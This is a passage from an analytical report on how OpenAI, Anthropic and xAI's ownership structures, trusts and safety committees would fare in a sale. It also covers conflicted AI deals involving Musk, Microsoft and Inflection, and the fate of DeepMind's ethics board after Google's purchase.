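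Delaware's terms are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) mentions only "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance" and doesn't give a number of days, but Not For Private Gain's paragraph-by-paragraph comparison of the two states' agreements lists the same 21-day rule for both, except in the clause about moving headquarters. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has said her office is willing to go to court.

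The California memorandum has no end date, and both parties must consent in writing to terminate it. A future attorney general could agree to end it, and the public would have no formal say. The Foundation's powers over directors and sales could end sooner, because they last only while it holds Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give that stock up. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the offering.

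### Whether OpenAI's safety terms would bind a buyer

OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Most public benefit corporations have no such rule. If choosing between bidders counts as a safety issue, the directors in the two-bid example would have to disregard B's extra $2 billion. Otherwise, they would balance the competing interests like the directors of any other public benefit corporation. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The Foundation would be wise to settle the question before a bid arrives, while nobody knows which interpretation would bring in more money.

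The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to add safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Under the memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested model delays and met no pushback.

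The committee's listed powers do not include approving a sale, and they might end after one. The committee has authority over the Foundation and its "controlled affiliates", and the company would no longer be a controlled affiliate if a buyer took control. The contract might survive the sale, but the buyer would control the company's side of it, and the Foundation would have to be willing to enforce its rights under it. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff.

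The buyer is not a party to either state's agreement, so the Foundation and the attorneys general have most of their influence before the sale closes. They could demand that the buyer sign its own promise to keep the framework and the committee, and the Foundation could withhold its consent if the buyer refused.

It is uncertain whether the Foundation would turn down a very high offer. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable shares pressed for his return. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety, so the episode did not test the board's commitment to safety. But the same groups would profit from a high bid and could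 put similar pressure on a Foundation that refused it.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* on October 26, 2026, and went public on November 19. The filing's prospectus, which describes the company to investors, lists five classes of common stock. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and on a close reading of the filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz at thezvi.

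| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors; generally no other votes | No |
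| E | Employees other than those co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic's Class N shares limit the voting power of its large investors. Amazon could not vote its Class N shares for a sale of Anthropic to Amazon, except in any vote the law gives that class. If Amazon sold those shares to an unaffiliated investor, they would generally become voting Class A shares, but Class A as a whole can never outvote the founders on general matters.

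The seven founders in Founder LLC include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also has 1.6% of the total vote through personal holdings of Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* coverage, or about 11% for all seven. If they all agree, they have about 61%.

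The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a different kind of power, the right to elect directors. Anthropic designed it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this right would phase in as time passed and the company raised money. The Trust now appoints and removes four of the seven directors. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates this majority to April 14, 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, though Kingston accepts only with reservations that the Trust really elects a majority. According to thezvi, one of the Trust's seats also comes with complications. A problem with any one of the four could cost the Trust its majority.

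### A merger proposal at Anthropic, step by step

Suppose a larger company offers to buy Anthropic through a reverse triangular merger. The board votes first. If the Trust's four directors vote against the deal, it fails by four votes to three. If one of the four has a conflict of interest and withdraws, the rest might split three to three, and the deal would still fail.

The trustees cannot vote on the offer; the four directors they appoint can. Those directors owe duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, and must judge the offer for themselves. If one of them supported the deal, it could pass by four votes to three even if the trustees opposed it. The trustees could replace that director, but they would need to learn about the deal and act before the board voted.

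If the board approves the deal, it also needs a majority of all stockholders' votes. The Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which would ordinarily include a merger. Four founders could therefore adopt a merger that the other three and every other investor opposed, unless the charter gives another class its own vote. They could also block a merger that everyone else supported.

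The Trust usually has no vote at this second stage. Class T may have a vote in special cases, such as a merger that would cancel the Trust's own share. Under the general terms, the Trust's power over a merger comes from the board. The Trust can block a merger as long as it keeps its board majority and its directors agree with the trustees. It cannot force a sale, because the founders can vote the sale down.

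The founders could have personal reasons to favour a buyer. Each still holds about 240 million Class A shares, and the buyer would probably want to employ them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge reduces what they would personally gain from a higher price, but not what they would gain from a generous new job. If the founders acted together and received something the other stockholders did not, a court could treat them as controlling stockholders. Approval by a committee of disinterested directors would then protect the deal under Section 144, and the Trust's appointees to the board would be natural members of that committee. The Trust may itself count as a controlling stockholder, because it has the right to choose most of the board.

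A buyer would have little chance of taking control of Anthropic without the board's approval. It could offer to buy Class A shares directly from investors, but even all of them would give it only 49.9% of the general vote and no power over the Trust's seats. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that this structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

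A licence-and-hire deal could bypass both the Trust and the other stockholders. The board might block the licence, but the founders and researchers could still leave. The Class F share eventually ends once enough founders have gone, so a company that hired most of them could leave the Trust in charge of a developer that had lost the people who built its models.

### Whether stockholders can undo the Trust

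Before the offering, critics questioned whether the Trust had any real power. Anthropic's advisers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and the stakes rose. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The Trust might therefore be able to do only what the stockholders would tolerate.

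Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, consider the check sensible. They call it a "kill switch" and explain it as protection against guardians who harm both investors and the mission.

The prospectus answers part of the criticism. It confirms that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and it shows that outside investors cannot win a general vote by themselves. If the concern was Amazon and Google, the new structure makes them much weaker.

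On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can still overrule the Trust if they act together. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E votes. Employees' votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who had given up the most money from a sale would have the most influence. That makes Class E a better check than an ordinary employee vote, though employees may also be loyal to the founders who hired them.

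The threshold for this joint vote matters a great deal in a sale. If the founders supported a merger that the Trust's directors rejected, and could win over enough employees to take away the Trust's seats, they could install new directors and approve it. The higher the threshold, the more likely the Trust's refusal would be to stop the merger rather than delay it. According to thezvi, the founders cannot do this alone through the Class F share.

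The choice of trustees matters as much as the thresholds. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is a gamble on the trustees' character. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore share the founders' mission or hesitate to oppose them on important decisions. Frazier also found no explicit rule about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

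### After Anthropic's founders leave

Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended. Each group will serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, according to a Reuters story published by KSL. With seven directors, no group would have more than three, so even a buyer that could win every election would need at least two annual votes to gain a majority.

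The staggered terms protect the company less while the Trust still has four seats, because a hostile buyer could win only the other three. They would matter much more if the Trust had already lost its power. Class A investors would also have far more influence over a merger, because the founders could no longer outvote them.

The prospectus also covers the possibility of someone not bound by Anthropic's mission acquiring the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But the buyer could appoint most of the board, and the duty to balance interests would do little to stop the new directors from weakening the safety framework.

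An agreed merger could remove even that duty, along with the Trust's seats, by replacing Anthropic's charter. Anthropic has no charity as its parent and no agreement with the attorneys general like the ones OpenAI made. Unless the Trust's directors obtained a covenant from the buyer before they voted, the buyer could change the framework within the limits of the safety laws.

### xAI inside SpaceX

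xAI started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, and had reportedly given up that status by May 2024. Fan and Nguyen discuss it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a start-up with an innovative form of governance, but little of that form was left when SpaceX bought the company. After the change, xAI's directors could still consider the public's interests in a sale but no longer had to.

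SpaceX owns xAI and could sell xAI's shares to another company through an ordinary board decision. SpaceX's stockholders would probably get a vote only if xAI made up substantially all of SpaceX's assets, which is unlikely because SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

If a vote were necessary, Musk could probably decide it. He held 79% of SpaceX's votes when it bought xAI, more than the two-thirds that Texas law requires by default for a merger or a sale of that size. SpaceX has since sold shares to the public in an offering that, according to The Straits Times, concentrated power with Musk. Texas's 2025 reforms would also make it hard for other stockholders to sue over a sale they disliked.

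xAI has no known trust, foundation or separate class of directors that could refuse a buyer on safety grounds. Its controlling owner can protect a safety framework effectively if he wants to, since nobody can outvote him, but he can also drop the framework or sell xAI to someone who will. State and European safety laws would still apply after a sale, but xAI's ownership structure would impose no further safety duties on the buyer.

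### The three developers compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve a merger or sale | The company's board and stockholders, and the Foundation in writing | The board, then the stockholders, with 50.1% of general votes in the founders' share | SpaceX, as xAI's owner |
| Who can block it | The Foundation | The Trust, through its four directors, or any four of the seven founders | SpaceX's board, and in practice Musk |
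| Guardian's financial interest | 26% of the company | None for the trustees | No guardian |
| How the guardian could lose its power | The Foundation gives up its Class N stock | The founders and employees overrule the Trust, on thezvi's reading | Not applicable |
| Special notice to a public authority | 21 days to the attorneys general before the Foundation consents to a change of control | None known | None known |
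| What binds the buyer afterwards | Only what the Foundation or the attorneys general obtain from the buyer | Only what the board obtains from the buyer | Only what SpaceX obtains from the buyer |

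## AI deals in which a negotiator had interests on both sides

Elon Musk controlled SpaceX and ran xAI when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The purchase is the clearest case so far of one person having interests on both sides of a frontier developer's acquisition, and it followed two smaller deals between Musk's companies. Cases involving Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI show other ways negotiators' interests can conflict.

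### xAI buys X

In March 2025 xAI bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, which Musk had acquired in 2022. Musk was xAI's chief executive and X's chief technology officer, and he sat on both boards. xAI paid X's owners in its own shares. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion net of debt, which gave X's owners about 29% of the combined company.

A single legal team advised Musk, xAI and X on the merger of the two companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk's SpaceX, xAI Merger*. Musk announced the merger on X the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. Fortune (2026) quotes his explanation that the two companies' futures were "intertwined", a reason he could give for almost any deal between his companies. When SpaceX bought xAI ten months later, it also acquired X and X's debts.

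### Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI

In November 2025, Tesla's stockholders voted on a nonbinding proposal for the company to invest in xAI. They cast about 1.06 billion votes for it and 916 million against, and holders of more than 473 million shares abstained. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed. In January 2026, Tesla disclosed that it was investing anyway, putting $2 billion into xAI's preferred stock as part of a $20 billion funding round.

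Musk owned a larger percentage of xAI than of Tesla, so he stood to gain if Tesla overpaid for its stake in xAI. Tesla said it had invested on market terms consistent with those agreed by other investors in the round. Matching other investors' terms is a reasonable safeguard if those investors bargained hard and had no reason to please Musk.

A few weeks later, Tesla's xAI stock became SpaceX stock. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public offering, shows that Tesla owned 18,990,195 SpaceX shares in May 2026. At the price used in the xAI deal, those shares were worth almost exactly the $2 billion Tesla had paid. At the expected offering price of $135, they were worth about $2.6 billion.

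Some Tesla stockholders had objected to xAI long before this investment. In June 2024, a group of pension funds sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware, alleging that he had founded a competitor to Tesla and diverted talent and resources to it. Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas has since complicated the case. *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move* (Price, 2026) reports that stockholders appealed in May after a judge dismissed a fiduciary duty suit against Musk and the directors. By September, three such suits, probably including the xAI suit, were before the Delaware Supreme Court, according to *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State* (Corso, 2026).

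The choice of state could decide whether a court hears the claims. Texas law lets a company require shareholders to hold at least 3% of its shares before suing on its behalf, and Tesla has adopted that requirement. A 3% stake was worth about $47 billion at Tesla's market value in late November 2026.

### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in its own shares. GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal* attributes the valuations of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI to an unnamed source. Each xAI share was exchanged for 0.1433 SpaceX shares, based on reported share prices of $75.46 for xAI and $526.59 for SpaceX. The deal left xAI's former owners with 20% of the combined company.

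Musk's ownership stakes gave him less reason to favour one side than his control of both companies might suggest. Forbes estimated at the time that he owned about 42% of SpaceX and 49% of xAI. Suppose xAI was really worth $200 billion, so the combined company was worth $1.2 trillion. xAI's owners would have received shares worth $240 billion, a gain of $40 billion at the expense of SpaceX's owners. Musk would have gained on one stake and lost on the other:

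*Musk's net gain = (49% − 42%) × $40 billion = $2.8 billion*

That is little compared with his total holdings of more than $500 billion. An investor who owned 1% of SpaceX and none of xAI would have lost $400 million. As in the SolarCity case, investors who owned shares in only one of the companies had the most to lose from a bad price.

Musk also had interests that other stockholders did not share. In November 2025, xAI granted him a performance award, which SpaceX took over in the merger. The award then entitled him to SpaceX shares equal to 0.20% of the company each time its valuation reached one of 12 milestones. He had met the first milestone before the merger and received 25,172,695 shares for it, worth about $2.7 billion at the merger price.

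In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the award, including the shares Musk had already earned, and replaced it with about 302 million restricted shares, 12 times the number he had earned for the first milestone. The new terms are harder to meet because SpaceX must also build data centres in space with an enormous amount of computing power. But Musk can vote all the new shares before he earns any of them. Each share carries ten votes, and together they make up almost 5% of SpaceX's total votes.

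Antonio Gracias, another SpaceX director, runs the investment firm Valor, which leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements. The payments total about $20.2 billion over the life of the leases, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. If SpaceX itself is the guarantor, the merger made Valor more likely to be paid. Valor's funds also owned SpaceX shares, so Gracias had interests on both sides of the deal.

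This time the companies had separate law firms: Gibson Dunn for SpaceX and Sullivan & Cromwell for xAI. xAI's lawyers had worked for Musk before, and one had been a lead lawyer on his purchase of Twitter. *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger* (Philyaw and Curriden, 2026) quotes a Gibson Dunn partner as saying that the team had to "tackle related party transaction issues", but does not explain how it did so.

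The newspaper To Vima, citing disclosures to investors, reports that the boards set the price themselves, each deciding what its own company was worth as of Friday, January 30. The deal closed the following Monday. Morgan Stanley did not give a fairness opinion, which is a bank's written view that a price is fair to stockholders. To Vima notes that these opinions are less common in deals between private companies.

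The long section of SpaceX's prospectus on its dealings with directors and large stockholders mentions neither a special committee nor a fairness opinion for the xAI merger. SpaceX adopted a written policy for reviewing such dealings only in connection with its public offering. Under the policy, the audit committee reviews these dealings, and members may not discuss or vote on any in which they have an interest.

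SpaceX probably could have formed a committee. The board later judged that three long-serving directors, Donald Harrison, Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek, met the stock exchange's independence rules. They would still have needed to show that they had no stake in xAI and felt free to refuse Musk, who had enough votes to replace them.

### What changed because both companies were private

A listed company would have had to do much more before buying xAI. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' and officers' liability, cites the columnist Matt Levine's list of what normally happens when two listed companies controlled by one person merge. The companies form independent committees, hire outside advisers, obtain fairness opinions, hold a stockholder vote and disclose what their boards discussed. Levine adds that some shareholder would probably dislike the merger and sue.

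The timing affected several things:

- Price. Neither company had a daily share price, so there was no market value against which to check the boards' figures. SpaceX's stockholders also could not register their disapproval by selling on an exchange.
- Disclosure. The early reports of the valuations relied on unnamed people and a memo to employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC eight weeks after the deal. The version that disclosed the details of Musk's award and Valor's leases is dated June 3, four months after the deal.
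- Approval. Musk already had enough votes to decide the matter at SpaceX, so going public first would not have given other stockholders a veto unless the company had chosen to give them one. But a proxy statement would have told them about his interests before the deal closed.
- Lawsuits. Private companies have fewer stockholders, and many of SpaceX's investors had backed Musk for years and might want to invest in his next company. Once a company is listed, anyone can buy its shares, including investors who owe him nothing.

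Neither company was a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's tests for conflicted deals did not directly apply. The D&O Diary reports that two new Nevada entities were set up on January 21 to carry out the merger. Nevada recently narrowed the duty of controlling stockholders, who essentially must not use undue influence to make a director or officer breach a duty in a way that gives the controller a special benefit. Nevada courts also presume that a deal is proper if a committee of disinterested directors approves it. xAI's minority investors would therefore have had a harder case than investors in a Delaware company.

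SpaceX's accounts provide little evidence about the price. The company treats both the X and xAI mergers as deals between "entities under common control". US accounting rules generally require the buyer in such deals to record the assets at their existing book value, so the accounts need not show xAI as a $250 billion purchase, and an auditor had no need to check that figure. The phrase also suggests that Musk controlled both companies, which makes it more plausible that the merger was exempt from filing with the competition authorities.

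Because the companies were private, some scrutiny of the deal came only after it closed. In June 2026, SOC Investment Group wrote to the SEC that it thought SpaceX's prospectus omitted details about xAI. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that the group pointed to staff departures and Musk's statement that xAI needed to be rebuilt. The group thought SpaceX might need to test whether xAI's assets had lost value, and complained that the company's disclosures did not discuss this. SpaceX had by then owned xAI for four months, so even a complete answer would have come too late to affect the terms of the deal.

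### Was it a rescue?

Critics argue that Musk used a successful company to save a struggling one. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue compared with SpaceX. Much of that revenue came from Musk's other businesses. Regulators were also paying more attention to xAI after its chatbot spread sexualised images. About half of its 12 co-founders had left by the time of the D&O Diary's article. If xAI could not have raised money elsewhere on good terms, SpaceX should have been able to negotiate a low price, and an independent committee would have had reason to try.

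Supporters see the merger as good strategy. Musk argues that data centres on Earth will not get enough power for AI, and that SpaceX can put them in orbit. In Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026), the PitchBook analyst Ali Javaheri says that rockets, broadband and AI could reinforce one another in one company. This may be right, but a good reason to merge does not show that 0.1433 was a fair exchange ratio. SpaceX could have sold xAI capacity in its orbital data centres under an ordinary contract instead of merging.

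The strongest evidence supporting the merger price comes from xAI's funding round the month before. Tesla's $2 billion investment converted into $2 billion of SpaceX shares at the merger price, which implies that SpaceX valued xAI at about the price Tesla had just paid. If the other investors in the round paid the same price, it had recently been accepted by investors who were free to decline. However, the investors in that round included Musk's companies and long-standing backers, and buying a small stake does not carry the same risk as buying the whole company.

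SpaceX's share price gives weaker support. The stock traded at around $133 in late November, about 26% above the merger price of about $105 (adjusted for a five-for-one split in May 2026). Stockholders might have gained more if SpaceX had paid less for xAI, and the share price alone does not show how much of the gain came from rockets, satellites or AI.

A committee at SpaceX could have asked for a lower price, looked for other ways to work with xAI and recorded its reasons. SpaceX has given outsiders little sign that such a committee existed or did any of this. A committee could not have removed the uncertainty about xAI's value, because nobody knows what a frontier developer will be worth in ten years.

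### The proposed merger of SpaceX and Tesla

Musk is handling a possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla very differently. Both companies are now listed, and on October 20, 2026 he told analysts that each had formed a special committee at stockholders' request. International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Because I'm a conflicted party, I can't actually be in the discussions". Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026) reports that his brother Kimbal, a Tesla director, also has to stay out.

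A merger with SpaceX was not on the agenda when Tesla's stockholders met on December 3. The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting* reports that Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, confirmed that she leads the company's committee. She told the meeting, "we have not yet reached agreement and we cannot guarantee that we will". Sriram and Roy (2026), in *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom*, put the value of a combined company at about $3.5 trillion.

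The committees were reportedly bargaining over how many SpaceX shares Tesla's stockholders would get for each Tesla share. Freedom Bunker's *Biggest Deal In History?* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives late-November prices of about $400 for Tesla and $133 for SpaceX. At those prices, a Tesla share was worth three SpaceX shares. A 20% premium would raise the ratio to 3.6 and shift about $154 billion from SpaceX's owners to Tesla's.

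Such a premium would cost Musk about $31 billion on paper because he owns about 40% of SpaceX but only about 20% of Tesla. The SpaceX figure is inferred from the prospectus and excludes awards he has yet to earn and options he has not exercised. Musk therefore has a reason to want a low price for Tesla, so Tesla's other stockholders need someone else to negotiate for them. He might still accept a high price because the merger could give him much more control over Tesla's business than his current stake does.

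The committees have weaknesses. Musk has publicly called the merger a good idea, so every member knows what he wants even if he takes no part in their meetings. He can also replace SpaceX's directors. Ira Ehrenpreis sits on both boards, though he was not among the five committee members the Financial Times named. Mint's *SpaceX and Tesla are joined at the hip* reports that several directors of the two companies have personal or business ties to Musk. The California Public Employees' Retirement System voted against Denholm's re-election because it considered her not independent enough of him. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported her, and she won.

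Tesla's stockholders could block a merger, because it needs a majority of all Tesla shares. If Musk votes his 20% in favour, the deal needs another 30% of the shares, which is 37.5% of those he does not own. That is hard to reach if many small investors do not vote, but it does not require a majority of the shares held by others. Tesla could voluntarily require one.

| | SpaceX and xAI | SpaceX and Tesla |
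|---|---|---|
| Status of the companies | Both private | Both listed |
| How they set the price | Each board valued its own company | Committees negotiate, starting from market prices |
| Known safeguards | Separate law firms | Separate committees, with Musk excluded |
| Who can stop the deal | The boards, and in practice Musk | Either committee, either board or Tesla's stockholders |
| When stockholders learn the details | Most became public four months after closing | Before Tesla's stockholders vote |

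Musk's conflict of interest is at least as great as it was in February, but he now needs the approval of Tesla's stockholders, who can sell their shares, vote against him or sue. Bloomberg reported in January that SpaceX had considered merging with Tesla before it decided to buy xAI. The xAI deal had fewer outsiders to persuade, though that may not be why SpaceX chose it.

### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

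Reid Hoffman had an interest in both companies when Microsoft made its licence-and-hire deal with Inflection in March 2024. He had co-founded Inflection with Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan two years earlier, and had been a Microsoft director since 2017. He was also a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that had invested in Inflection. Suleyman had a different conflict, because Microsoft was offering him a job as head of its consumer AI business.

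Hoffman's roles were public, and he had dealt with a similar conflict before. In March 2023 he left OpenAI's board to avoid problems between OpenAI and the AI companies Greylock had funded. Leaving a board is a stronger step than recusal, because a director who recuses himself from one discussion may still hear about the company's plans in others.

It is unclear how far Hoffman withdrew from the Inflection deal on either side. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did not mention Hoffman or any recusal in the memo announcing the hires. Microsoft's board may not have voted on the deal, because the company paid roughly $650 million, about 0.02% of its market value, and managers can often approve deals of that size. Recusal mattered more at Inflection, because the deal decided that company's future.

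On the day of the announcement, Hoffman wrote that Inflection's investors would have a good outcome. Press reports put their returns at 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment. Those returns make it less likely that he sacrificed their interests to help Microsoft, though investors in a leading AI company had presumably hoped for more. Microsoft's stockholders had little reason to complain about such a small payment.

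### OpenAI's talks with Anthropic

OpenAI's directors considered a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, in the days after they dismissed Sam Altman. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, so they could not profit from a high price. Dario Amodei had much more at stake because he led Anthropic and might have ended up running both companies. OpenAI's employees also had an interest because they were about to sell some of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

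The accounts differ on who started the talks. Reuters, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that month that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the companies, and that he had declined both.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave a different account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he did not know whether Anthropic or another director had made the first contact, but he described a proposal from Anthropic to merge the companies and put its own leaders in charge. He recalled a call between the board and Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei. He said that he had been very unhappy with the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

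Sutskever's account is sworn and first-hand, but he was recalling a chaotic weekend from two years earlier, was unsure how the contact began, and had opposed the merger. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. The Reuters report came within days, but readers cannot tell who its sources were or what they stood to gain. The accounts agree that the two sides discussed a merger and that it went no further.

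The directors held no shares, which protected them from one kind of conflict, but they lacked the time to value Anthropic, hire bankers or consult the people whose support they needed. The public learned of the approach within days, but Sutskever's account became public only because Musk had sued.

### Musk's bid for OpenAI

On February 10, 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The group included xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, and Valor, the investment firm run by Gracias. OpenAI was planning to free its for-profit business from the nonprofit's control, which would require compensating the nonprofit fairly. A high outside bid could make it harder for OpenAI to justify low compensation.

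Musk and OpenAI's leaders accused each other of acting out of self-interest. Altman, who led the business and sat on the nonprofit's board, said that Musk was probably trying to slow OpenAI down. Musk's lawyer replied that OpenAI's insiders planned to sell the charity's assets to themselves for a fraction of what Musk had offered. Both accusations were plausible, because Musk would have gained control of a rival and the people running OpenAI had reasons to want the nonprofit to accept less.

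The nonprofit's board rejected the bid on February 14. Its chair, Bret Taylor, called the decision unanimous and described the bid as an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition. Taylor did not mention a recusal. Altman could easily have stepped aside, and the decision would have been more credible if directors with no role in the business had made it and published their reasons.

Musk had also weakened his own offer two days before the rejection, when his lawyers told a court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI's board stopped the conversion and preserved the charity's mission. This fit his claim that he wanted to protect the charity, but it also made the bid look like a tactic in his lawsuit. OpenAI later called the bid a sham.

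The nonprofit did better by refusing Musk's bid. In the October 2025 restructuring, it kept control and received a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, roughly a third more than Musk had offered. The directors could not have known this in February. The bid and pressure from the attorneys general may also have helped the nonprofit get better terms.

The accusations continued when Musk's lawsuit reached trial in April 2026. *Elon Musk bringt OpenAI vor Gericht* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that Musk wanted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, removed and more than $100 billion paid to the nonprofit rather than to himself. OpenAI responded that he had once sought full control of the company and proposed merging it with Tesla.

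### What case reports can show

Reports of individual deals usually show which safeguards the parties used or skipped, but they cannot show what would have happened if the parties had chosen differently. A committee might have bought xAI at the same price, and the outcome at Inflection might have been the same if Hoffman had been absent.

The evidence is also incomplete and could mislead. Much of it comes from sources produced for other purposes, such as a prospectus written to sell shares or testimony in a lawsuit between rivals. A deal in which the conflicted executive stepped aside would attract less attention, so conflicts may look more common and worse managed than they are. Musk is involved in five of the seven cases here. He has more money, voting power and companies than almost any other executive, so his deals are a poor guide to how an ordinary founder with one company and a job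 offer from the buyer would behave.

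## What happened to safety commitments after AI developers were bought

A sale's effect on a developer's safety commitments can take years to appear. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in January 2014, has by far the longest record, while SpaceX has owned xAI for only ten months. DeepMind's founders also asked for more protection than most sellers do.

### DeepMind's ethics board

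DeepMind's founders wanted Google to accept an ethics board that would oversee their technology. The board's powers apparently came from an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that the two sides signed in the year before the purchase, according to 9to5Google's summary of a 2019 profile of DeepMind in The Economist's magazine 1843. The agreement barred Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. This account relies on an unnamed person familiar with the deal, and the contract is not public.

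If the account is right, Google agreed to let a board control any AGI that DeepMind built, even though AGI might have been the most valuable thing it was buying. The agreement had two likely weaknesses. First, Google owned DeepMind once the sale closed, so unless someone else had also signed, Google controlled both parties to the contract and could have them amend it. The founders could protest or resign, but the public had no right to enforce the agreement. Second, the board would gain control only when somebody decided that DeepMind had built AGI, and until then the board might have little to do.

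Outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything. The Guardian reported in 2017 that DeepMind had consistently refused to name the members, describe their discussions or confirm that they had officially met. The newspaper had received one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the company had convened the board and that its discussions were confidential because it was internal. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council that Google set up as part of the deal, which was probably the same body. Isaacson writes that it met once, at SpaceX in 2015, and that attendees included Musk and Reid Hoffman.

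DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence, which suggests they doubted that the agreement was enough. They reportedly considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. The talks failed, and Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort was over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

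DeepMind therefore still had an ethics review seven years after the sale, but the buyer's managers dominated it. Internal review can still be useful. Schuett notes in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that DeepMind's review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. But a committee inside the company is in a weak position to refuse something the parent badly wants.

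Google had good reasons to keep control. It supplied the computing power and money DeepMind needed, and covered its losses for years. Without the sale, DeepMind might have had to find another rich backer with its own demands. The founders obtained the ethics board by selling, so it is hard to say that the sale destroyed it.

### DeepMind's ban on military use

The founders also got Google to promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to Time. For several years, Google's own policy moved in the same direction. In 2018, after a backlash over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google made a company-wide pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. This pledge was narrower than the promise to DeepMind's founders because it allowed other military work, but it covered far more of Google's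 business.

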